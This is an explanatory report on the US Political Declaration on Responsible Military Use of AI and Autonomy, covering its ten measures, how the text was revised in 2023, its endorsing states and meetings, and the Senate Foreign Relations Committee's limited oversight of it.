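# The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

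## What does the Declaration ask of states?

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy ("the Declaration") is a set of guidelines on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use AI. The US State Department proposed it in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it.

A political declaration is a public statement by governments of how they intend to behave. Unlike a treaty, it creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores it may face embarrassment or complaints from its partners but does not by itself break international law. In the United States, a treaty also needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, after the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations ("the Committee") has considered it. The Declaration needed neither step. The Committee's interest in it comes from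 its other job, overseeing the State Department.

Military AI includes much more than weapons. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) count payroll and accounting software, as well as tools for promoting personnel, combining intelligence data and helping commanders make decisions. Shawn Steene, who advises the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks, a law-of-war adviser to the US Army, was not involved. Their commentary, published at West Point, is the closest thing to drafter's notes on the Declaration.

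### The Pentagon policy behind it

Depp (2024) writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that the first draft essentially restated principles from earlier US policy documents. One of these is the set of five ethical principles the Defense Department adopted in 2020, which say its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Another is Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, three weeks before the State Department unveiled the Declaration.

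The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers only weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and the weapons must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once activated also needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development starts, and from a slightly different group of three senior officials before troops receive it.

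Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive sets out when a weapon needs extra scrutiny. It does not ban certain weapons, as Lawfare has explained, though people inside and outside the Pentagon often think it does. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite imposed no major new limits, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. In June 2026 the White House ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The requirements above come from the January 2023 version, which was available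 to the Declaration's drafters.

### The launch and the definitions

The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance released the first version of the Declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, the last day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit produced its own general call to action, but according to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the US government wanted a text that would define "in far more granular detail" what irresponsible behavior by a state looks like. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary of state for arms control, described the American approach to the summit as "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should adopt AI but with attention to safety and the law of war. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note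 in the *American Journal of International Law*, places the text in a wider US effort to set guardrails for military AI without prohibiting it.

The November text of the Declaration, reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), defines artificial intelligence and autonomy in its body. Artificial intelligence is, roughly, the ability of machines to do things that normally take human intelligence. The examples in the text include spotting patterns, learning from experience, predicting outcomes and generating recommendations. Autonomy is a spectrum and involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation.

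These definitions are loose, and the Declaration acknowledges that states interpret both terms differently. The list of examples in the February version ended with "taking action" instead of "generating recommendations". The November version has the same scope and still covers weapons, since it adds that an AI application could guide an autonomous physical system.

### The ten measures

The November text has ten measures, lettered A to J, each of them something that states "should" do.

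Under measure A, which is general, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles and put them into practice. Under measure B, they should take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI in line with their obligations under international law. In a legal review, lawyers examine a new capability before troops receive it. Steene and Jenks add that training in the law of armed conflict or a channel for reporting violations could count as a step. States should also consider how AI might help them protect civilians.

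Under measure C, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications", which include but are not limited to weapons. According to Steene and Jenks, the measure deliberately omits use because measures B, E and G deal with it. They give the double review in Directive 3000.09 as an example of good practice.

Under measure D, states should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias. Under measure E, they should ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care at every stage, from development to use. Under measure F, the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system should be transparent to the state's own defense personnel and auditable by them.

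Under Measure G, states should train anyone who uses a system, or approves its use, to understand what it can and cannot do well enough to judge its use in context. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations by reflex.

The last three measures concern engineering. Every system should have explicit, well-defined uses and be designed for them (H). It should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing for those uses throughout its life cycle, and if it keeps learning after delivery, the state should make sure that critical safety features have not degraded (I). States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to respond, for example by deactivating a system that misbehaves (J). Measure J applies to much more than weapons. The commentary's example is the automatic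 self-destruct system on a space rocket, which reacts faster than a person monitoring the launch could.

After the measures, the Declaration lists what endorsing states "will" do, a firmer verb than the measures use. They will implement the measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, keep talking to one another, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other governments. The list sets no deadline and names no body to check whether states comply.

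### What changed between February and November

The February text had twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced at the time. Ten remain as measures, one moved to the closing commitments, and one was dropped.

| February practice | November place | Change in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | B | "Effective steps" became "appropriate steps"; AI "will only be used" lawfully lost its "only"; new sentence on protecting civilians |
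| Human control over nuclear weapons | None | Deleted |
| Senior oversight | C | No longer "all" high-consequence capabilities; officials now oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Principles for military AI | A | "Publish" deleted; states now adopt "these principles" |
| Appropriate care | E | "Including appropriate levels of human judgment" deleted |
| Unintended bias | D | "Deliberate steps" became "proactive steps" |
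| Auditable methods | F | Transparency added; "relevant defense personnel" named as the auditors |
| Training | G | Automation bias added |
| Well-defined uses | H | None |
| Testing over the life cycle | I | Monitoring of self-learning systems became one example of how to check them |
| Ability to deactivate | J | Design requirement became an example of a safeguard; "serious failures" became "failures" |
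| Continued discussions | Closing commitments | Sentence on exports of military AI deleted |

The introduction also changed. The February version, excerpted in beSpacific's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), held only the use of AI in armed conflict to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The November version holds all military use of AI, including in peacetime, to applicable international law.

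Depp attributed most of the edits to haggling over single words and judged all but the nuclear one to be either improvements or very minor. That is fair for the edits on bias, auditing and automation bias. It fits less well with three changes Depp does not discuss: the removal of the phrase on human judgment and the sentence on exports, and the new wording on deactivation. Under the February text, states were to build military AI so that they could switch it off, but since November that ability has been one example of an appropriate safeguard, and a state can choose another. The pledge to keep discussing the practices remains among the closing commitments, although Depp wrote that the revision abandoned it.

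### The nuclear provision

Under the deleted practice, states were to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this promise jointly in 2022, in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the practice as the one significant innovation in a text that otherwise repeated existing principles. The practice also drew much of the press coverage, including the headline of DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*.

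The November text does not mention nuclear weapons. Depp says the subject was dropped because many signatories were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons, which they thought would legitimize the weapons. This is plausible, since many states without nuclear weapons reject them on principle, but Depp names no government that objected. Steene and Jenks do not discuss the deletion.

The deletion did not change American policy. In 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, and the Trump administration reaffirmed a similar commitment in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026). But the deletion removed the chance to have dozens of other governments endorse the same sentence.

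### Does it require a human in the loop, or ban any weapon?

The Declaration does neither. None of its ten measures requires a human in the loop, meaning a person who must select each target and authorize the attack on it. The closest passages are the introduction's reference to "a responsible human chain of command and control" and the "context-informed judgments" of measure G. A commander who understands an autonomous weapon, decides that it suits the situation and launches it would satisfy both, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

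The February phrase about "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not have required a human in the loop either. It comes from Directive 3000.09, under which the Pentagon can approve fully autonomous weapons, and the US government has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the context. But the phrase did make human judgment part of the care states should take. Steene and Jenks explain other wording choices in measure E but not why the phrase was removed.

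All ten measures concern how states develop and use AI, and none names a kind of system that states should not build. This was intentional, since the accompanying US fact sheet lists among the Declaration's goals preserving states' right to self-defense and their ability to develop and use military AI responsibly.

### A worked example: a target-recognition tool

Suppose the army of an endorsing state buys software that scans drone video, draws a box around every vehicle it classifies as an enemy tank, and attaches a confidence score. An officer looks at the box and decides whether to strike.

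Before the tool reaches the troops, the army's lawyers should check that soldiers can use it lawfully (B). They might ask whether the officer sees enough of the picture to tell a tank from a civilian truck. The state should also consider whether the tool could flag ambulances near the target, though it need not add this feature. Software that helps to choose targets is surely a high-consequence application, so senior officials should oversee its development and deployment (C). The state decides who counts as senior. In the United States the tool would probably not need the special review under Directive 3000.09, because the officer still selects each target.

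The developers should write down what the tool is for, such as finding tanks in open country by daylight (H), and test it for that use (I). If most of the training footage came from a desert, the tool may mistake tractors for tanks once the army moves to farmland, and someone should check for this kind of unintended bias (D). The army's auditors should be able to see the training images and test results (F), though the army may have to negotiate for access if a private contractor owns them. Officers should learn when the tool tends to fail, and learn not to approve its boxes by habit (G). If the software updates itself with new footage, the army should check that it still holds back when its confidence is low (I). The army should also be able to shut the tool down or otherwise respond when it behaves in unintended ways (J). The people involved should take appropriate care at every stage (E),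 and the army should make all of this part of its ordinary practice (A).

The Declaration sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum time for the officer to study each box. The army may do all the testing itself. It also defines the tool's use, and can change that definition when the fighting moves into a city.

If the army removed the officer and connected the software to a drone that dives on whatever the software labels a tank, the same measures would apply. On Steene and Jenks's reading, the tests and safeguards should then be stricter, because a failure would do more harm. But no measure would require the army to put the officer back. The Pentagon would have to send this version through its senior review twice, unless the deputy secretary waived the review. Any other endorsing state should have senior officials oversee the project, but could choose the form of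 oversight.

### Criticism of the wording

Most published criticism dates from February 2023 and concerns the first draft. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* states both of the usual complaints in its headline.

The revision made the Declaration vaguer, at least by a simple count. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" occurs in four of the twelve February practices and in six of the ten November measures. Steene and Jenks do not answer critics by name, but they defend several of the qualifiers. They argue that testing and safeguards should be "appropriate" because risks differ, and a payroll program needs fewer precautions than a missile. The text refers to "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate, as when an army tunes its promotion software to favor officers with language skills. States should "minimize" unintended bias because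 nobody can eliminate it.

These answers are reasonable for a text that has to cover everything from accounting to air defense, but they leave open who decides what is appropriate in a given case. In practice, the state that owns the system decides. Outsiders will have trouble challenging its judgment because, as Steene and Jenks make explicit, measure F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defense establishment audit its systems.

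The complaint that the Declaration can't be enforced is harder to answer. The analyst Michael Klare, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), called the principles commendable but pointed out that any state, including the United States, could endorse them and then "violate them with impunity". Ousman Noor of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty.

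Steene and Jenks themselves stress that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters any state's legal obligations. They defend it on the grounds that the law of armed conflict already binds every state, that endorsement entails practical work inside defense ministries, and that the Declaration is "still only a first step". The strength of this defense depends on whether existing law is adequate for military AI, which the American approach assumes and campaigners for a treaty deny. Klare's objection holds either way, because the only evidence that a state is keeping its word is the "appropriate information" it chooses to release.

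## Who endorsed the Declaration, and what did its meetings do?

A government joins the Declaration by publicly stating its support. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that the February 2023 text won limited backing and that the United States revised it to attract more. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration.

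### How the count grew

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023, the week of an international AI safety summit in Britain, that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. On 13 November the State Department announced that the United States had joined 45 other states, for a total of 46. A Defense Department news story of 22 November, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), put the number at 47. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) reported that Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave the number as 51 in January 2024.

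A senior State Department official counted 53 endorsing states shortly before their first plenary meeting, held on 19 and 20 March 2024. A 54th government joined during the meeting, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* by CISSM, the university center that co-hosted it. The White House counted 56 in October 2024, and Palayer and Bruun give 58 for the end of December, the latest documented figure. While 22 governments joined in the five months after Harris's announcement, only four joined in the nine months after the plenary.

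Most of the small differences between reports come from whether the writer included the United States. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* leaves it out, so its 45 matches the State Department's 46. Two other differences of one are harder to explain. InnovationAus' *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms* reported that Australia had signed with 30 other countries, 31 in total, in the week Harris announced 32. The Pentagon gave a figure of 47 only days after the State Department gave 46. In both cases, another government may have signed in between, or the sources may have counted the United States differently.

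### Who the endorsing states are

American officials often said that the list went beyond "the usual suspects". The table shows 23 of the endorsing states, grouped by region and alliance.

| Group | Endorsing states |
|---|---|
| NATO members | Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, United States |
| Rest of Europe | Austria, San Marino, Ukraine |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea |
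| Middle East and Africa | Bahrain, Liberia, Libya, Malawi |
| Caribbean | Dominican Republic |

The officials had a point, since few American initiatives on military technology bring together countries as different as Libya, Malawi and San Marino. But the endorsing states with the most advanced AI are mostly American allies. The South China Morning Post listed ten endorsing states as a group that included several leaders in AI development, and all but Singapore have a defense treaty with the United States.

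A state can endorse the Declaration and still want a treaty. Austria endorsed it and led one of its working groups. It also sponsors the UN General Assembly's resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons, and in April 2024 it hosted a conference on regulating them that drew 144 countries.

### The absent powers

In March 2024 The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, relaying a Fox News Digital report, listed Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries that had not signed the Declaration. Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) added Iran, North Korea and most Arab and Muslim-majority states.

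There is no public record that any of the six has joined since. Palayer and Bruun do not name the four governments that joined between March and December 2024, so their count does not rule out that one of the six was among them, but a Chinese or Russian endorsement would have been major news. China, India and Israel took part in the second REAIM summit in September 2024 but also declined to adopt its non-binding document. The organizers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

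The governments that have not endorsed the Declaration hold different positions on international rules. Brazil, speaking for 42 states in September 2025, said they were ready to move toward negotiating a new instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, so it is very unlikely to be staying out because it dislikes such rules. Israel voted against a UN resolution on military AI that December, as did Russia and the United States. Israel's absence also matters in practice because the Declaration covers software that helps pick targets, and Israel already uses such a system, known as Gospel.

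### The first plenary

The State and Defense Departments held the closed plenary at the University of Maryland with CISSM, the university's center for international and security studies. Representatives from 60 countries attended, 161 people in all, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), 46 of the countries, including the United States, had endorsed the Declaration, and the other 14 were observers that had not. About eight endorsing states therefore did not attend.

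The delegates were diplomats, officers and civilian officials, and the agenda ranged from armed drones to maintenance and personnel software. Much of it followed the Pentagon's own approach. Delegates heard from the chief architect of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, who took them through this online guide to putting the department's ethical principles into practice. South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, among others, explained how they were writing their own policies. Delegates repeatedly raised the problem of unintended bias, which can cause a military system to mistake a civilian for a fighter.

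Ted Lieu, a California congressman who co-chaired a new bipartisan task force on AI, represented Congress and joined a discussion on the first day. He sits in the House of Representatives, so he is not on the Committee.

### What the working groups were for

The endorsing states set up three working groups to run until the next plenary, planned for 2025. Each group took three of the ten measures, leaving only measure A, the general promise to adopt the principles, unassigned.

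The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered the engineering measures (H to J) on well-defined uses, testing, and safeguards such as the ability to shut a system down. Madeline Mortelmans, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, said the United States had chosen this area because it had the most to offer there. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said that even defining a system's use is harder than it sounds, and gave the example of lawyers whom courts had fined for filing ChatGPT-written briefs that cited invented cases.

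Canada and Portugal led the accountability group, which dealt with the people who build and operate the systems. It was to work on appropriate care, documentation that defense personnel can audit, and training (measures E to G). Austria, at first alone, led the oversight group, which covered legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, and unintended bias (measures B to D).

It is hard to tell from outside what the groups achieved. Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' job as promoting the Declaration through technical exchanges, shared best practices and the development of technical standards. UN Web TV's description of a later event on the Declaration mentions expert exchanges and "capacity-building activities", which help governments acquire skills and procedures they lack. Some practical work evidently took place, but neither account names a guideline, report or standard that a defense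 ministry could use.

### Is it worth meeting without the rivals?

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubted that the plenary would matter much. In remarks reproduced by The Blaze, he called the State Department's effort commendable but described the participants as "a hodgepodge of nations" and pointed out that the countries whose military AI is most worrying were absent. He saw the meeting as a way to share information rather than make policy.

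American officials largely accepted that description but argued that sharing information was worthwhile. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that poorer countries could "get ahead of the issue" by setting up policies before they bought military AI. The official said even the invitation had been useful, because each government had to decide which of its agencies should be represented. The United States was also supposed to benefit. Mortelmans gave the example of Ukraine, which has used AI and autonomy in war.

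Stewart argued for the plenary's format, which let officials discuss their difficulties with other officials in private. The UN includes every country and has to deal with every issue, while the REAIM summits also bring in activists and other groups. The State Department's official said only that disagreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons should not stop governments from making progress elsewhere. The department did not present the plenary as a substitute for those talks.

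The officials' case is sound but limited. An endorsing state's army can misidentify a target or trust a machine too much, and better testing and training would help whether or not China had signed. Several endorsing states, beginning with the United States, also have serious military AI. But the Declaration does not restrain powers that have not endorsed it, and an army that fears falling behind them may be tempted to cut short the testing that the Declaration recommends. The case also depends on the meetings continuing, because governments have to keep talking to their partners to learn from them.

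### What happened after the plenary

Under the plan, a different endorsing state would host a plenary each year. Between plenaries, smaller groups of countries would hold workshops and wargames and report back.

The last event that can be documented was much more modest. Supporters of the Declaration held a side event at the UN on 29 October 2024, a little over an hour long, on how endorsing states were carrying it out. There is no public sign that the 2025 plenary took place. Officials could have met quietly, but they gave interviews about the first plenary and the co-host published an account of it, so a second one on the same scale would probably have left some public record.

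The UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI still listed the Declaration among state-led initiatives, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026) in the following edition of the yearbook. The UN report also recorded a complaint that initiatives outside the UN, however useful, could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts. The document from the third REAIM summit, in February 2026, does not mention the Declaration, but this is weak evidence of decline because the document's list of related initiatives mostly covers developments since the previous summit.

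After the February summit, Horowitz and Kahn described the United States as stepping back from leadership on the subject in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Horowitz had promoted the Declaration at the Pentagon and has since left government. They suggested that REAIM could take over some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration. The wording suggests that this work had stopped or shrunk, though they do not say when or why.

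### The Declaration under the Trump administration

In 2024 Stewart's bureau at the State Department, the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability, was responsible for the Declaration. That October, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which directed the government to design its rules for national security AI to reflect American leadership in building "broad international support for rules and norms". The accompanying fact sheet, the source of the figure of 56 endorsing states, presented the Declaration as part of the progress already made.

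President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance, and directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum calls the old one outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". Neither document mentions the Declaration, although the fact sheet names leadership in international AI diplomacy as a pillar of the president's AI plan.

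Much of the Declaration's content survives as domestic policy in the new memorandum, NSPM-11. It calls for testing, for training people to understand what AI systems can and cannot do, and for systems that their users can monitor and correct. It also holds commanders responsible for respecting the law and civil liberties. The Pentagon adopted the ethical principles behind the Declaration during Trump's first term, so this overlap is not very surprising. But the memorandum changes the role of American diplomats. It instructs the secretary of state to develop a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI, and does not give the State Department the task of promoting shared rules for military use.

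None of this, including the rescission of NSM-25, withdrew the American endorsement, which dates from 2023 and did not depend on the memorandum. The administration is not known to have publicly renounced or reaffirmed the Declaration. The text has no procedure for leaving and sets no schedule of meetings, so a government that loses interest can stop taking part.

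## What has the Senate Foreign Relations Committee known and done about it?

The Committee has had little recorded involvement with the Declaration. The State Department reported the text to Congress under a disclosure law. A department official described it inaccurately to the Committee in November 2023, and a senator asked about it by name in May 2024.

### The Committee's powers

Officials testify at public hearings, and senators can follow up with written questions for the record, which the Committee prints with the answers. The Committee also examines the president's nominees for ambassador and for senior State Department posts before the full Senate votes on them. In May 2024, Senator John Barrasso reminded Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, that before her confirmation she had committed in writing to work with allies to draw China into arms control. He then asked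 how often she had met Chinese officials about China's nuclear weapons.

Bills that authorize the State Department's work can create offices, give them duties and require reports. The Committee could use one to require a yearly report on what the United States has done to carry out the Declaration.

The committee's strongest power is over treaties, which need a two-thirds Senate vote (advice and consent). Many international commitments don't go through this step. Presidents also make binding executive agreements based on an earlier treaty, a statute or their own constitutional powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The Declaration is not binding, so it doesn't need the Senate's consent.

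### Did the State Department report it to Congress?

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the secretary of state to send Congress the international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. The Act originally covered only binding agreements. The Committee called it "highly-limited and long-outdated" in its 2022 *Report on section 5947, Enhancing Transparency on International Agreements and Non-Binding Instruments*. In December 2022, Congress passed an amendment that added "qualifying non-binding instruments".

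The amended text, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* (2022) in the U.S. Code, requires the secretary to report at least monthly to the leaders of both houses and the responsible committees, including Senate Foreign Relations. The change took effect in September 2023, too late for the first version of the Declaration but in time for the November revision.

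A non-binding text qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. Under the department's regulation, officials should consider factors such as whether the text matters to relations with another country, presents a new commitment for the whole nation, requires a change in US law, or interests Congress or the public. The Declaration required no change in the law, but it involved dozens of governments and had drawn considerable press coverage, so it was a reasonable candidate.

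The Act exempts instruments that take effect under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This exemption could have covered the Declaration, which is about armed forces and which the Pentagon helped to launch. But the State Department evidently treated it as a diplomatic instrument. The Congressional Research Service lists a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" among the qualifying instruments whose legal basis the department has published. Apart from the word "Understanding", this is the Declaration's full title, so it is almost certainly the same text.

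The Committee should therefore have received it, though perhaps not promptly. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department make its reports under the Act more timely and complete. The publisher of Lawfare has sued the department over late and missing publications, and on 31 August 2026 a federal court let the case go ahead.

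These reports contain little beyond the text of each instrument. The secretary must describe the legal authority for each one and, according to a summary in the Congressional Record (2022), any new law or regulation needed to carry it out. The department gave the same legal explanation for every non-binding instrument published through July 2026, that the president represents the nation in foreign affairs and decides how to conduct diplomacy. A senator who read the filing would learn what armed forces should do under the Declaration, but not whether the U.S. military was doing it.

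A non-binding text also qualifies for reporting if the Committee's chair or ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) writes to the secretary about it. The ranking member did this in April 2025 to seek the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the secretary included the diplomatic notes in the May report. The chair or ranking member could likewise request any guideline that the Declaration's working groups adopted, unless the Pentagon exemption covered it.

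### The hearing of 15 November 2023

Two days after the State Department announced that 46 states had endorsed the Declaration, the Committee held a hearing on American leadership in AI. Eleven senators attended the 81-minute hearing, according to its transcript, *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2024).

The choice of witnesses made a close look at the Declaration unlikely. Nathaniel Fick led the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, and Matthew Graviss was in charge of the department's own use of data and AI. The arms control bureau, which ran the Declaration, had no witness at the hearing. Fick's prepared statement covered the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the British safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI, but not the Declaration.

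Ben Cardin, the Democratic chairman, opened by saying that discussion of AI had focused too much on the military and the private sector. He said that leadership on AI could not be "left to generals without diplomats". The Declaration was an example of diplomats working on military AI, but Cardin did not mention it.

The Declaration came up in an exchange about AI in nuclear weapons systems. Biden was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that day, and the press had reported that they might pledge to limit this use of AI. Senator Robert Menendez asked why such an agreement with China would matter and whether the administration planned to extend it to other countries. Fick said that communication with China was valuable in itself, and cited the Declaration as an example of the behavior the United States wanted to become the global norm.

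Menendez then asked how anyone would enforce a promise about nuclear launches. Fick replied that a foundational principle of the Declaration was that "there needs to be a human in the loop" for lethal systems of any kind. He said fully machine-enabled lethal systems were unacceptable. He agreed that Menendez was right to ask about inspection and enforcement, but referred that question to colleagues elsewhere in the department.

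Fick's description does not match the declaration's text. None of the ten measures requires a person to approve each attack, and the November revision had dropped the sentence on nuclear weapons, the subject of Menendez's question. A senator who relied on Fick's answer would have concluded that the United States and 45 partners had renounced fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon has a procedure for approving them.

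Fick may have been thinking of the separate promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. The department used the phrase in that context. In her written testimony to the Committee, *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence*, Jenkins (2024) called for all five recognized nuclear powers to keep a "human in the loop" for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons.

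The slip is understandable in a live answer from someone whose bureau did not run the Declaration, but nobody corrected it. No senator named the Declaration during the hearing. The printed questions for the record, from Cardin, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, cover subjects such as digital trade, Chinese AI rules and labels for AI-generated content. Menendez ended his turn by promising a written question about poorly paid data workers. FedScoop's *State Department officials say they're trying to set the tone globally* mentioned the Declaration as news from that week but did not include Fick's account of it.

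### Doubts about voluntary rules

Before Menendez spoke, Cardin and the senior Republican, Jim Risch, had raised a doubt about AI rules in general that also applies to the Declaration. Cardin asked whether the United States was just leading by example or seeking something more enforceable, since China, Russia and North Korea would not follow voluntary guidelines. Risch asked whether anyone present thought China or Russia would comply with a norm when it was against their interest. He also raised the problem of detection, asking how anyone could get countries that misbehave in public to behave "in a laboratory with the door closed and locked."

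Fick first proposed innovating faster than rivals and using export controls to keep the most advanced chips from them. He also wanted a broad coalition to support norms of responsible behavior. He did not expect adversaries to comply, but he thought the norms would make them outsiders and give the United States "the legitimacy and the moral authority to call them out".

That argument works best when others can see a violation. Jenkins described a good example. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct missile tests that destroy satellites. By May 2024, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, and 155 had supported a UN resolution calling for it. Such a test is hard to hide because it leaves debris in orbit. Jenkins told the senators that debris from an earlier Russian test had forced the International Space Station to move a couple of times.

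Careless testing of a targeting program leaves no such trace. Foreign governments might learn of it only after a mistake in war, and even then they would struggle to tell bad software from an officer's bad decision. Cardin later spoke up for political understandings where binding agreements were out of reach, but he was talking about nuclear arms and agreements that satellites could verify, and satellites cannot check whether an army has trained its officers to question a computer's advice.

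### Senator Young's questions

Cardin said this at a hearing on 15 May 2024 that was mostly about Russian and Chinese nuclear forces and about weapons for Israel. But Jenkins, the only witness, brought up the Declaration in her opening statement and wrote in her testimony that 55 states had endorsed it. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who had helped organize the Senate's education on AI, then asked her what the biggest challenges were in implementing the Declaration. The exchange takes up about a page of the printed record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Future of Arms Control and Deterrence* (2025).

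Jenkins's answer was mainly about membership. She said the challenge was to get as many countries as possible to join, and she hoped that China might be one of them. She also said that "over 160 countries" had attended the March plenary, but her later written answer to Menendez showed that this was the number of participants, not countries.

Explaining the Declaration to anyone new to the subject, Young said that if China joined, values such as privacy, openness, transparency and consumer protection would become part of the AI products it hoped to sell abroad. This was also inaccurate, because the Declaration covers military systems and contains nothing about privacy or consumers. The transparency it asks for is toward a state's own defense personnel.

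His question about whether the absence of China and other competitors put the United States at a disadvantage was better founded. Jenkins said it did not necessarily do so at such an early stage. Young suggested that countries outside the Declaration had more flexibility but that the United States gained more by aligning others with its values. Any disadvantage is probably small, because the Declaration bans no weapons and most of its measures are precautions that a competent military would want anyway.

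The department gave more information in its answers to written questions. Menendez, who had not attended, asked again about AI and nuclear weapons, and this time the department cited the American, British and French commitment without attributing it to the Declaration. Jenkins also told him that the endorsing states would hold workshops and produce "deliverables such as reports", and she offered briefings to members and their staff. If the Committee accepted, it could ask what happened to the reports, which the public accounts of the working groups do not mention.

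### The hearings of 2026

Marco Rubio belonged to the Committee in 2023 and 2024, though he is not on the attendance list for either hearing. As secretary of state, he is now responsible for the Declaration. When he testified to the Committee in 2026, Senator Pete Ricketts asked him about export controls on chipmaking equipment. Rubio said the United States wanted to lead on the technology and on "the standards that will govern how AI is used". The rest of his answer, as reported in PBS News' *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*, was about jobs and the social pressures that losing them would create.

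Thomas DiNanno, who holds Jenkins's old post, testified on 24 March 2026, weeks after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired. He argued that modernizing American weapons, including a fleet of 150 B-21 bombers, would push China toward arms control talks (Salem, 2026, *Arms control head says continued weapons modernization will grab China's "attention"*). Legis1 reported that Democrats warned the administration was dismantling the offices it would need to negotiate the next agreement. They were worried about nuclear arms, but the Declaration depends on the same part of the department.

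### The Armed Services Committee's rules

The Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and writes the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, does the Senate's more detailed work on military AI. Earlier defense acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 and to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

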